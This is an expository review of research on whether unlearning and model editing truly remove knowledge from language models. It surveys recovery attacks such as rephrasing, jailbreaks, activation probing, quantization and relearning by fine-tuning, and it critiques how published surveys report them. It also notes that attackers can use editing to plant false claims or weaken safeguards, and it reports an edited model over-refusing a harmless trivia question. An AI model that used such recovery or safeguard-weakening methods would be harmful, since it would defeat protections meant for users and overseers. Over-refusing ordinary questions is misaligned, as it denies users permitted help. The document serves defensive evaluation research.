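If a new prompt recovers removed knowledge, any user can recover it, because prompting requires only typing text. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to delete single facts from GPT-J by training it to give a meaningless reply. They then rephrased the question and counted a fact as recovered if it appeared among 20 candidate answers. This is a reasonable standard for a phone number, because an attacker could call all 20. On facts from CounterFact, rephrasing recovered 29% of those deleted with ROME and 49% of those deleted with MEMIT. Including paraphrases in the deletion helped only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases.

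Twenty candidate answers can include the right one by luck, especially for questions with few plausible answers, such as which continent a country is in. The percentages may therefore overstate how much knowledge the models had kept.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its developers had scored how much familiarity with the books the model showed when continuing Harry Potter passages, and this score had fallen by 77%. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, raised the score modestly, as did giving the model a few lines or a summary of the books. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not close the gap with the original model, though that model also did poorly in those languages.

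Changing the task made a much larger difference. On trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did roughly as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers, so no attack was needed to find the remaining knowledge. The developers' score gave more weight to distinctive Harry Potter terms, which their method had trained the model to avoid.

Researchers later found similar weaknesses in other methods. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that putting irrelevant text before a question could bring back answers. According to Ren and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding automatically optimized text to the prompt.

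*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests five methods, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO, on two models, and scores each unlearned model by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. This suits safety evaluation because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Taking the highest score also inflates the result by chance, but only slightly on a large test. If ten independent attacks all left a model guessing on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the best would score about 27% instead of 25%.

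### Reading and altering activations

Someone with the weights can also inspect the model's intermediate computations. Patil and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities and found that a deleted answer often ranked high at these layers but not at the last one. With 20 candidate answers per fact, they recovered 38% of the facts deleted with ROME. They recovered 18% with a single guess, so luck cannot explain the whole result. For facts from zsRE deleted with MEMIT, the recovery rate reached 89%.

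Edits that insert a false answer can also leave the original answer recoverable. After using ROME to make such edits, Patil and colleagues found the original answer in the model's intermediate layers for 99% of CounterFact facts but only 21% of zsRE facts. Their defence, which removes the answer from those layers, reduced the recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing the question still recovered 28% of the facts.

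Lynch and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of the Harry Potter model. On easy two-option questions, the classifiers picked the right answer as often as they did with the original model. Such results need careful interpretation, because a classifier can sometimes find a pattern the model never learned, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* showed with images.

Cancelling a direction in the activations gives firmer evidence. Łucki and colleagues calculated how unlearning had shifted the average activations on other hazardous questions, and removed that shift while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original's 64.4%. They did not change the weights or tune the correction to produce the benchmark's answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The RMU model had passed a test that reads from a single layer, so a negative result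 on that test is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed.

A 2026 paper by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explains mathematically how a model can hide an answer this way. A model's last step, the decoder, turns activations into token scores. Suppose that moving the activations along some direction changes every token's score by almost the same amount, to within ε. The probabilities then hardly change, so information stored along that direction barely affects the output. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves two bounds:

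I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · V

Here, I denotes how much one quantity reveals about another. S is the sensitive answer, R is the activations, Z is the next token and C is the text so far. V is the variance of the answer-dependent signal along the hidden direction. N is a related measure of the signal's spread that equals V when the signal is normally distributed, and τ² is the variance of the noise. If N and V are 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the activations reveal at least one bit about the answer, but the output reveals at most 0.04 bits.

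The theorem proves that this kind of hiding is possible but doesn't show that unlearning causes it. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a small decoder for each layer on part of the forget set and used it to generate answers from the rest. One question about a news story had the answer 2005. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but decoders attached a few layers earlier produced 2005 in both cases. They report substantial leakage across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, including from models trained with RMU, which had done well in earlier tests that used simpler classifiers on multiple-choice questions.

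Holding back part of the forget set prevents the decoder from repeating its training answers, but the decoder could still make educated guesses, such as a plausible year for a recent event. To measure the effect of guessing, a tester would have to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the articles.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's weights. Each weight can take 16 possible values in a 4-bit version and 256 in an 8-bit version. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to regain forgotten knowledge when quantized to 4 bits, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision models.

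Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can erase the small changes made by unlearning. Suppose the allowed 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the 4-bit model loses the change. The 8-bit values would be about 0.006 apart, close enough to keep 0.52 and 0.54 distinct.

Rounding a model's weights is a clean test because it adds no facts to the model. On news articles from MUSE, 4-bit rounding lowered the original model's knowledge score from 63.9 to 54.4, so a rise in an unlearned model's score is not a general benefit of rounding. People often quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, and could undo unlearning without meaning to. A model that passes the test has changed enough that rounding doesn't restore the knowledge, but other methods might still recover it.

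### Training on text that lacks the answer

Further training is the most powerful test of whether removed knowledge can be recovered, but its results are the easiest to misread. Lynch and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model on excerpts making up about 10% of the books, which brought its familiarity score close to the original model's. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the books directly answer some of the test questions, so the model may have learned those answers again.

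Hu and colleagues tried to exclude such answers. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget Harry Potter, then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model's answer to which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves was "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining. In similar experiments with Harry Potter and TOFU, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing name or title when the unlearning had been light, but recovery became harder with more unlearning.

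They also retrained models on general public information related to WMDP's questions, after checking that it contained no direct answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' replies to 70 questions from 1 to 10:

| Unlearning method | Before | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
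| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

The ratings reward relevant, well-written replies, and gradient ascent can leave a model producing garbled text, so some of the recovery may be in fluency rather than hazardous knowledge. Recovery also depended on the test format. Models unlearned with RMU readily regained their multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get them to complete sentences about the same material.

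A smaller experiment suggests why related text helps recover removed knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then used unlearning to remove the lists. They retrained it on fragments that ended at "Anthony" and left out "Mark". The model produced the pair again in all 100 tests when the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23 when they had contained it three times, and in none when they had contained it once. Knowledge that appears often in training data may therefore be the hardest to remove, though lists of names are very different from a subject such as virology.

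Studies disagree about which training text best restores forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* concluded that text on the same topic as the forgotten material works best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) later found that the sets of on-topic text were larger, so models trained on them for longer. When they trained on every set for the same number of updates and compared the best results reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about the characters.

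That comparison measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise without the model regaining a fact. In a stricter second experiment, they made a model forget ten invented authors from TOFU and counted a success only if it produced an author's exact full name. Retraining on other questions about the same authors recovered fewer names than retraining on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same form. At one stage of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered no names, while the similarly worded ones recovered them after a few updates. A model is very unlikely to guess an invented full name by chance, so this is strong evidence that it had kept the names. A developer who tests only with on-topic text can therefore miss knowledge that the model still has.

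*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that lower the probability of old answers, such as NPO, generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU, are more resistant to fine-tuning on other subjects. The first finding fits Łucki and colleagues' results, in which retraining on five forgotten texts restored 94% of the loss under RMU but 51% under NPO. The second seems to conflict with their finding that fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set also undid RMU. However, that set covers general biology, which may be too close to hazardous biology to count as another subject.

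None of the newer evidence suggests that standard methods have become robust. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work from 2026 in which Bakman and colleagues recovered forgotten knowledge with a single fine-tuning step. Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly retrained unlearned models on a small part of MUSE's news articles, and for every existing method they compared, the models regained much of what they had lost.

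### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed the most convincing test of this kind, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead and that a model had learned this from its training data. If unlearning removes the date completely, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases:

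I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another.
2. They apply unlearning to all of these facts.
3. They retrain the model on four fifths of them, or 628 facts.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

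If retraining a model on the fact that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 also brings back the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain, the second fact must still have been in the weights, because it can't be worked out from the first. The retraining only has to undo the model's general tendency to withhold such facts.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned were dates of events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. They wrote the unlearning texts as plain statements and the tests as multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on one format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, with no more than a 5% loss of accuracy on other material.

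That rate is not the recovered share. It is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The 88% recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining as a share of the original model's accuracy, not the share of lost knowledge that it regained. If the original model scores 65% and unlearning lowers this to 30%, a rate of 88% means that retraining raises accuracy to about 57%. The model has then regained about 27 of the 35 lost points, or 78%. The rate would be 46% even if retraining had recovered nothing. Deeb and Roger still find that retraining brings accuracy close to its original level.

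Two further experiments support the design. In the first, the researchers trained a model on four fifths of a set of invented birthdays, none of which it had learned before. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the training taught it little or nothing about those birthdays. The small excess may be luck, because the score is the best of several training runs.

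In the second, they built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden rather than removed. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched but reduced accuracy to 35%. The model still answered 82% of questions about other birthdays correctly, so unlearning had hidden particular people's birthdays, not birthdays in general. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%, recovering 76% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

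Making the unlearning stronger did not prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger applied RMU more and more strongly to the dates, until accuracy on material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates.

When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, however, retraining recovered little after unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to chance, but it remained high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach models new facts before unlearning them, may overstate how robustly methods remove knowledge from pre-training.

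A negative result still does not prove removal, because each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so that recovering some would not recover the others. The design also needs independent facts, which rules out testing a capability such as programming, because someone who relearns part of it can work out more.

### False positives and broken models

In a soft token attack, the tester adjusts the numbers that represent words in the model's input. Researchers had used such attacks to argue that unlearning fails, but Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the attacks can also produce answers from models that never learned the material.

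One experiment measured how many artificial tokens it took to make Llama 2 give a particular TOFU answer. The average was 2.95 for a model that had learned TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had then unlearned it, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen it. The counts varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest real difference. In the next experiment, one artificial token could make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400, even though no training text contained those strings. Eliciting an answer this way therefore doesn't prove that the model retained it after unlearning.

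The extra information comes from the attack. An artificial token in these models consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, while 400 random characters carry only about 2,600 bits of information, so the tester can in effect write the answer into the input. An attack is more credible if it uses a short prompt in ordinary words, which has much less room for the answer, or if the tester tunes it on some questions and scores it on others.

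Chen and colleagues show that one kind of evidence cannot show that removed knowledge is recoverable, but they do not show that unlearning works. When they used the Harry Potter model as a chatbot and reworded their questions by hand, it revealed all the supposedly forgotten information.

Errors in the test data can also produce false positives. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment, retraining seemed to recover the forgotten birthdays, but some names appeared more than once with different dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared for models unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

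A damaged model can be mistaken for a resistant one, because a model that can no longer answer questions will also fail to reveal removed knowledge. Patil and colleagues made rephrasing attacks less successful by editing GPT-J more aggressively, but this also changed accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 points. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, NPO resisted recovery better than RMU, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to general damage to the model.

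TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, can help identify such cases, although it does not attempt recovery. It measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, and how much this pattern changes during unlearning. It does this separately for the target text, for neighbouring text that the model should retain, and for general text. If the pattern for general text changes at least three quarters as much as the more affected of the other two, TRIAGE labels the update "globally destructive". A failed recovery attempt on such a model is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed.

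In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the pattern by 7.05% for hazardous texts, 6.04% for neighbouring texts and 0.24% for general text. The model as a whole was therefore not broken, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose roughly a hundredfold on the neighbouring texts. Three other methods hardly changed the pattern for any of the texts. The labels also vary with the model and the benchmark, so a developer has to repeat the check for each unlearned model.

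## How openly the reviews report recovery

A company that wants to remove knowledge from a model may read one survey instead of dozens of experimental papers. If the survey does not report that brief retraining can bring the knowledge back, the company will not learn this. Even if the survey does report it, someone who reads only the abstract, the conclusion and the table of methods can easily miss a warning in a chapter on future research.

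A review reports recovery openly if a reader can find the answers to five questions in it:

1. Have researchers recovered supposedly removed knowledge, and do the abstract and conclusion mention it?
2. Which experiments show this?
3. How much knowledge came back, and after which unlearning method?
4. Does the table of methods include the warning?
5. What access did the attacker need?

This standard covers only findings that existed when each review was written. The answers below come from my own reading of the reviews, not from a published comparison.

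### Four reviews that discuss relearning

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, discuss relearning under a heading of its own. The table compares their paper with three surveys that also cover the subject:

| | Liu and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 version | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
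| Abstract | No mention | "Robustness" only | Suppression, but not recovery | Names relearning attacks |
| Main text | Among the challenges | Own heading | Most of a chapter | Chapters on threats and evaluation |
| Conclusion | A task for future research | Names relearning | "Limitations" only | Protection fails against attackers with more access |
| Figures for recovered knowledge | None | None | One | Several, all from one study |
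| Warning in the table of methods | None | For one type of method | None for gradient ascent | Grades for 13 methods |
| Attacker's access | Hardly separated | Prompts, inspection and fine-tuning | Not separated systematically | Three levels |

Shankar and colleagues come closest to the standard. They report figures from experiments by Łucki and colleagues, in which only 0.9% to 2.4% of a model's weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning. Setting those weights to zero raised accuracy on hazardous questions by at least 10 percentage points for every method tested.

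They are less careful to say which method each figure belongs to. In their chapter on threats, they report the full recovery that came from cancelling a direction in the activations, but don't say there that the unlearning method was RMU. A reader could wrongly conclude that every method failed completely, although the same test recovered much less after NPO and refusal training.

They also list soft-prompt attacks among the ways to recover hidden knowledge, but do not mention Chen and colleagues' finding that such attacks can produce answers a model never learned. Ren and colleagues report this problem, so their account of the evidence is more balanced.

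The three levels of access in Shankar and colleagues' survey are useful but not quite consistent. A black-box attacker can only send prompts. A gray-box attacker also knows something about the model, such as its architecture or which unlearning procedure the developer used. A white-box attacker has the weights and can see the activations. The survey places relearning at the gray-box level, but knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to retrain it. An attacker also needs the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. A company with a closed model should therefore consider what outsiders can do to the model as well as what they know about it.

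Barez and colleagues make this distinction more clearly by separating prompt attacks, analysis of the model's internal workings, and fine-tuning. They note that relearning threatens both open models and closed models that customers can fine-tune, and they list resistance to relearning among five qualities that an evaluation should cover. They cite all the main early recovery studies but give no figures, so a reader learns that models can relearn hazardous knowledge quickly but not how much of it they recover.

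The reviews also differ in how they describe the retraining text. Hu and colleagues used text related to the forgotten subject, with direct answers removed. Ren and colleagues correctly call this "related but benign data", but Barez and colleagues cite the study, among others, when they write that models relearned from a small amount of "benign, unrelated data". Shankar and colleagues also use "unrelated" for the ten texts that restored most of an RMU model's hazardous knowledge, although those texts covered general biology. The difference matters to developers who want to know whether ordinary customers could undo unlearning by accident.

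Ren and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why recovery works, and conclude that gradient ascent and its variants suppress knowledge instead of removing it. They cite at least seven experiments, including one by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which a model that failed a full question answered correctly when prompted with only part of it. Their only figure for recovered knowledge is 54%, from a prompt-based attack, and they give none for retraining, which was often the more powerful method in other studies.

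Their later chapter on practical gaps also weakens the message. There they ask, as if it were an open question, whether training a model for new tasks after unlearning might make the unlearning less effective, even though they had already reported experiments in which fine-tuning on other data brought forgotten knowledge back. Someone who read only that chapter would think nobody had tested this.

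In the December 2024 version of their review, Liu and colleagues call addressing relearning attacks crucial and list it as a direction for future research. They also recommend testing models after fine-tuning, because unexpected behaviour can re-emerge. They support this with four papers from 2023, which predate the main retraining experiments on unlearned models. They therefore present relearning as a risk to investigate, without telling readers that other researchers had already demonstrated it.

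Reviewers should report possible remedies with the same care. Shankar and colleagues describe a version of NPO that trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights. It reportedly matched another defence's robustness and ran more than 600 times faster, but they don't say what share of the knowledge an attacker could still recover after either defence. For another method, PCR, they report that three models refused 100%, 97.4% and 26.7% of requests during a jailbreak attack. These rates don't measure what remained in the models' weights.

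### Eight other reviews

The next table gives one relevant statement from each of eight other reviews, including two from the privacy literature and two about editing. It includes no grades, because one statement can't show how a whole review treats recovery.

| Review | Field | Statement | Message to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) | Privacy | Experimental results alone are not enough for privacy-sensitive uses | General caution |
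| Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) | Editing | Erasing is a matter for later work | Outside the review's subject |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) | Editing | Users cannot get around an edit to the weights | Reassurance |
| Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) | Privacy | Image generators regained erased concepts after harmless fine-tuning | Warning about images |
| Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) | Language models | Gradient ascent rates "high" for robust forgetting | Reassurance |
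| Qiu and colleagues (2025) | Language models | Many methods only suppress knowledge on the surface | General warning |
| Lizzo and Heck (2026) | Language models | Guaranteed forgetting remains an unsolved problem | General caution |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Language models and agents | The choice of recovery tests affects the results | Specific warning |

The two reassuring statements are the most worrying. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues wrote theirs, Patil and colleagues had already deleted facts by editing the weights and then recovered them. The survey would mislead a reader who wanted to use editing to erase private data.

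Li, Geng and colleagues' grade for gradient ascent is harder to excuse, because they wrote after the main retraining studies. According to Shankar and colleagues, the survey covers seven categories of adversarial evaluation, but someone who used only its table of grades would conclude that gradient ascent resists recovery.

In their subsection on language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues give no warning like the one about image generators, although researchers had published similar findings for language models by 2025.

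In their background chapter, Qiu and colleagues describe unlearning as a defence that can "purge hazardous knowledge" and so protect against people who try to extract it, but they later observe that many methods only suppress knowledge. In the abstract, they say they review metrics for robustness but do not mention that researchers have recovered forgotten knowledge. A busy reader is therefore more likely to see the claim that unlearning removes knowledge than the later caveat.

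Lizzo and Heck are cautious but vague. They call current solutions "immature", which could mean that a method is slow, damages the model or lacks a mathematical proof. A developer wouldn't learn from that word that someone with the weights can bring the knowledge back in a few training steps. Xu and colleagues are much more specific, because they require a developer to name each access condition and recovery route that a claim covers.

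### Dates and versions

The privacy survey of 2022 and the editing survey by Yao, Wang and colleagues both came out before Patil and colleagues published their attacks on edited models in 2023. They also came out before the 2024 experiments on unlearned models by Lynch and colleagues (February), Hu and colleagues (June), Łucki and colleagues (September), and Deeb and Roger (October). The absence of these studies from the two surveys is therefore not evidence of how openly they report recovery.

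Differences between versions complicate the comparison, because two people who cite Liu and colleagues' survey may have read rather different accounts of how far unlearning can be trusted. The survey first appeared in February 2024, the same month as the study by Lynch and colleagues. An early version cited Patil and colleagues' finding that sensitive information can survive an edit. The December version added Lynch and colleagues' study, the call to address relearning attacks, and a discussion of how companies could forge training logs. It also cited a reply by Suliman and colleagues, who found that the errors in a forged log may differ from those in a genuine one.

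For reviews written from early 2025 onward, timing is no excuse for omitting a recovery study, since Barez and colleagues were able to cite all five by then. In 2026, Shankar and colleagues rely heavily on Łucki and colleagues but do not discuss Deeb and Roger's experiment, which is among the best evidence that hidden knowledge stays in the weights.

Shankar and colleagues' search method may explain the gap. On the preprint site arXiv, they searched for titles containing "unlearn" together with either "large language model" or "LLM". Deeb and Roger's title contains only "language model", so the search would have missed it. They also added papers by hand, which can catch such omissions but evidently did not here. Still, a systematic search lets readers see why a study is missing, which they cannot do when a survey's selection can't be checked.

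### What the reviewers write about one another

Reviewers usually discuss earlier reviews to explain why another one is needed. Liu et al. call the surveys by Si et al. and Zhang et al. "preliminary" and present their own as the first in-depth analysis. Qiu et al. find other surveys too broad, too specialized, or out of date, since some lack much of the research published after October 2024. Barez et al. contrast their focus on the limits of unlearning with the broad overviews in earlier surveys. These comparisons help readers choose a survey by its coverage, but reviewers rarely discuss whether earlier reviews reported failures.

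Two reviews come closer to answering that question. Ren and colleagues object that earlier surveys sort methods only by technique, which makes it difficult to judge whether a method meets the expectations of regulators and users. Shankar and colleagues write that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues did not examine robustness, and that Le-Khac and Truong were among the first to assess what kinds of attacker an evaluation assumes.

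However, the citations in Shankar and colleagues' comparison are unreliable. The reference number beside Si and colleagues leads to a different review of machine unlearning, the one beside Qiu and colleagues to Le-Khac and Truong's survey, and the one beside Li and colleagues to a review of unlearning in neural networks generally. Shankar and colleagues also cite the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues for the claim that relearning quickly restores knowledge, after writing that this survey did not examine robustness. Other work supports the claim well, so this is most likely a numbering mistake, but a reader checking the citation would find a survey of methods instead of an experiment.

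### The arXiv rule on review papers

Most of these reviews first appeared on arXiv, which does not peer-review papers. In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators explained that they were receiving hundreds of reviews a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

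Shankar and colleagues' survey appeared on the site in July 2026, so the rule has not kept out all reviews of unlearning. We can't tell from one survey whether the rule has made such reviews fewer or better. If the survey passed peer review first, as the rule requires, the referees did not catch the mismatched references.

Peer review also takes time. Four of the five main recovery studies came out within nine months of one another, so a survey that waited a year for acceptance could have missed nearly all of them. A rule meant to improve reviews may therefore make them less current, unless their authors update them before posting. Readers should check when a review's literature search ended, because the posting date may be much later.

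### Whether a classification needs a verdict

A reviewer could object that a classification of methods does not have to judge them. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intended, so "removal-intended" is an accurate description of gradient ascent. They explain in a separate chapter that the intended removal does not happen.

Judging every method would also be difficult because the recovery experiments used different models, subjects and attacks, and many of the listed methods have had no such experiment. Putting grades side by side would wrongly imply that someone had compared the methods directly.

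A review that warns of a weakness in only one type of method could also lead developers to choose another type that has it. In their table of methods, Barez and colleagues list weakness against hostile fine-tuning as a limitation only of representation misdirection, the type that includes RMU. For gradient ascent they list "unlearning failure" and collapse, and for fine-tuning on replacement answers they list only the work of writing new data. But Łucki and colleagues' retraining also undid most of the effect of refusal training, which is a form of fine-tuning on replacement answers.

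The objection is unconvincing because some reviewers offer their tables as guides to choosing methods, not only as catalogues, and should expect readers to treat them as advice. Ren and colleagues write that their distinction helps guide the choice of techniques for different applications. Qiu and colleagues prefer their scheme to ones based on "objectives or intentions" partly because it is "usage-oriented", meaning that readers can use it to select a method for their situation.

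Suppose a privacy officer must have a woman's phone number removed from a model. Ren and colleagues' table lists gradient ascent under removal and describes it as reversing training to "negate the training influence" of the forget set. The row doesn't mention that the same researchers doubt the method works, so the officer could choose it for a property the researchers conclude it lacks.

Shankar and colleagues include a table that gives each of 13 gradient-based methods a level of forgetting and a grade for robustness. The table makes clear that the methods do not achieve true removal, but the grades only compare the methods with one another. NPO is graded "moderate", although they explain that small changes to the weights, such as those made in relearning, can reverse standard NPO. RMU, for which they report the most striking recovery figures, appears in neither of their two tables of methods.

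The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid grades, but reviews could still report the facts. For each method, a table could record who had tried to recover the knowledge, what access they had and how much they recovered, or "not tested" if nobody had tried. For RMU, it could include the finding that someone with access to the weights restored 94% of the lost accuracy on biology questions by retraining the model on five texts. This would give the result without comparing RMU with untested methods.

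Liu and colleagues want developers to publish an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", which would be a suitable place for the same information about individual models. The card would describe the people and organizations involved, the data to be unlearned, the unlearning method, and the evaluation results. They don't specifically require it to include recovery tests. Adding them would let a customer see whether the developer had tried to recover the knowledge or had only checked that the model no longer produced it in ordinary use.

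## Editing as a safety tool and as a means of attack

Model editing methods can update a fact, such as a prime minister's name, and can also change how a model behaves. Developers have used them to make models refuse harmful requests, withhold private data and forget facts. Attackers can use the same methods to plant false claims or weaken a model's safeguards, then publish the altered copy.

### Edits that reduce harmful answers

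Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built a test called SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions and 48 jailbreak prompts. ROME and MEMIT were unsuitable because they need a named subject, such as a person or country, and a harmful request often has none. The alternative they propose, DINM, needs one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe answer. The developer finds the layer whose activations differ most between the two answers, then trains one weight matrix in that layer for a few steps to lower

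c · [−log p(safe answer | harmful request)] + D_KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

The first term makes the safe answer more likely. The second is calculated on an ordinary question and keeps the model's predictions there close to the original ones. DINM also adds a fixed instruction to every user's request. These are the average shares of safe answers over five tests, most of which used requests that differed from the training example:

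| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 46% |
| Instruction only | 65% | 72% |
| Edit only | 82% | 80% |
| Instruction and edit | 89% | 97% |

Editing a randomly chosen layer lowered the figures in the last row to 80% and 68%. The choice of layer therefore mattered more here than Hase, Bansal and colleagues found when editing facts.

The edit also lowered Mistral's score on trivia questions from 51.2 to 47.5, partly because the model refused too often. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model might apologise and reply that it had no opinions. DINM also tended to make models repeat themselves.

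Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases harmful tendencies, while ordinary safety training only bypasses them. They trained a probe to measure how toxic the edited region's weights were. DINM reduced this measure by 2.72% and did not change the activations entering the region, whereas ordinary safety training changed the activations and left the weights about as toxic as before. This is weak evidence of erasure, because the reduction is small and DINM could not have changed the incoming activations for a given text, since it changes nothing before the edited matrix. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is hypothetical.

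### Switching off neurons linked to private data

*DEPN*, the method that sets "privacy neurons" to zero, also falls short of removing the private information. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) found these neurons by raising each neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the private text. They tested the method on BERT, an early language model, after training it on emails from the company Enron.

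For phone numbers, they measured exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the real one)

DEPN lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. Each extra point of exposure means that the real number ranks twice as high among the model's guesses, so this drop moves a number about 60 times further down the list. A model that had never seen the emails scored 1.58, so DEPN closed only 42% of the gap for phone numbers, and it closed less than a fifth for names.

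DEPN took 2.4% of the time needed to train the model on the emails and hardly affected the model's predictions of other emails. Training with differential privacy reduced exposure to 3.12, but took 181% of that time and made those predictions clearly worse. DEPN may suit a company that wants to make a leak less likely, but someone with the model could still find traces of the phone numbers.

### Editing methods as unlearning methods

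An editing method becomes an unlearning method if the new answer is a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared five editing methods with four standard unlearning methods in this way. In one test, Llama 2 7B had to forget 40 facts from its pre-training. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers, and the original model scored 0.82:

| Method | Forgotten facts | Same facts, reworded | Retained facts |
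|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

AlphaEdit gave the best balance, while ROME ruined the model. ROME's performance recovered when Li, Wang and colleagues merged the questions in groups of five, with a single refusal for each group, which reduced 80 edits to 16. Both ROME and MEMIT then slightly outperformed gradient difference.

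Editing did less well on facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. On questions about invented contracts, AlphaEdit lowered the score for facts the model was meant to keep from 1.0 to 0.25, while gradient difference lowered it only to 0.80. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that editing can make a model forget more effectively than standard unlearning in some settings, though it harms the model's other abilities, and that no method suits every case. Researchers have begun to include editing in their comparisons, and *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), for example, tests its method against ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

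These scores measure only what the models answer, and WISE even keeps its edits in a separate memory. Shankar and colleagues therefore classify editing as behavioural suppression. They also suggest that editing research could locate the knowledge and unlearning could then remove it. That plan depends on locating facts reliably, which causal tracing has not been shown to do.

### The argument that editing is dangerous

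Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, defend their title with four premises:

1. Editing methods are easy to obtain, cheap, effective and hard to notice.
2. Researchers have shown that such edits can do harm.
3. People can publish altered models without anyone verifying the changes.
4. Users and institutions are largely unaware of the danger.

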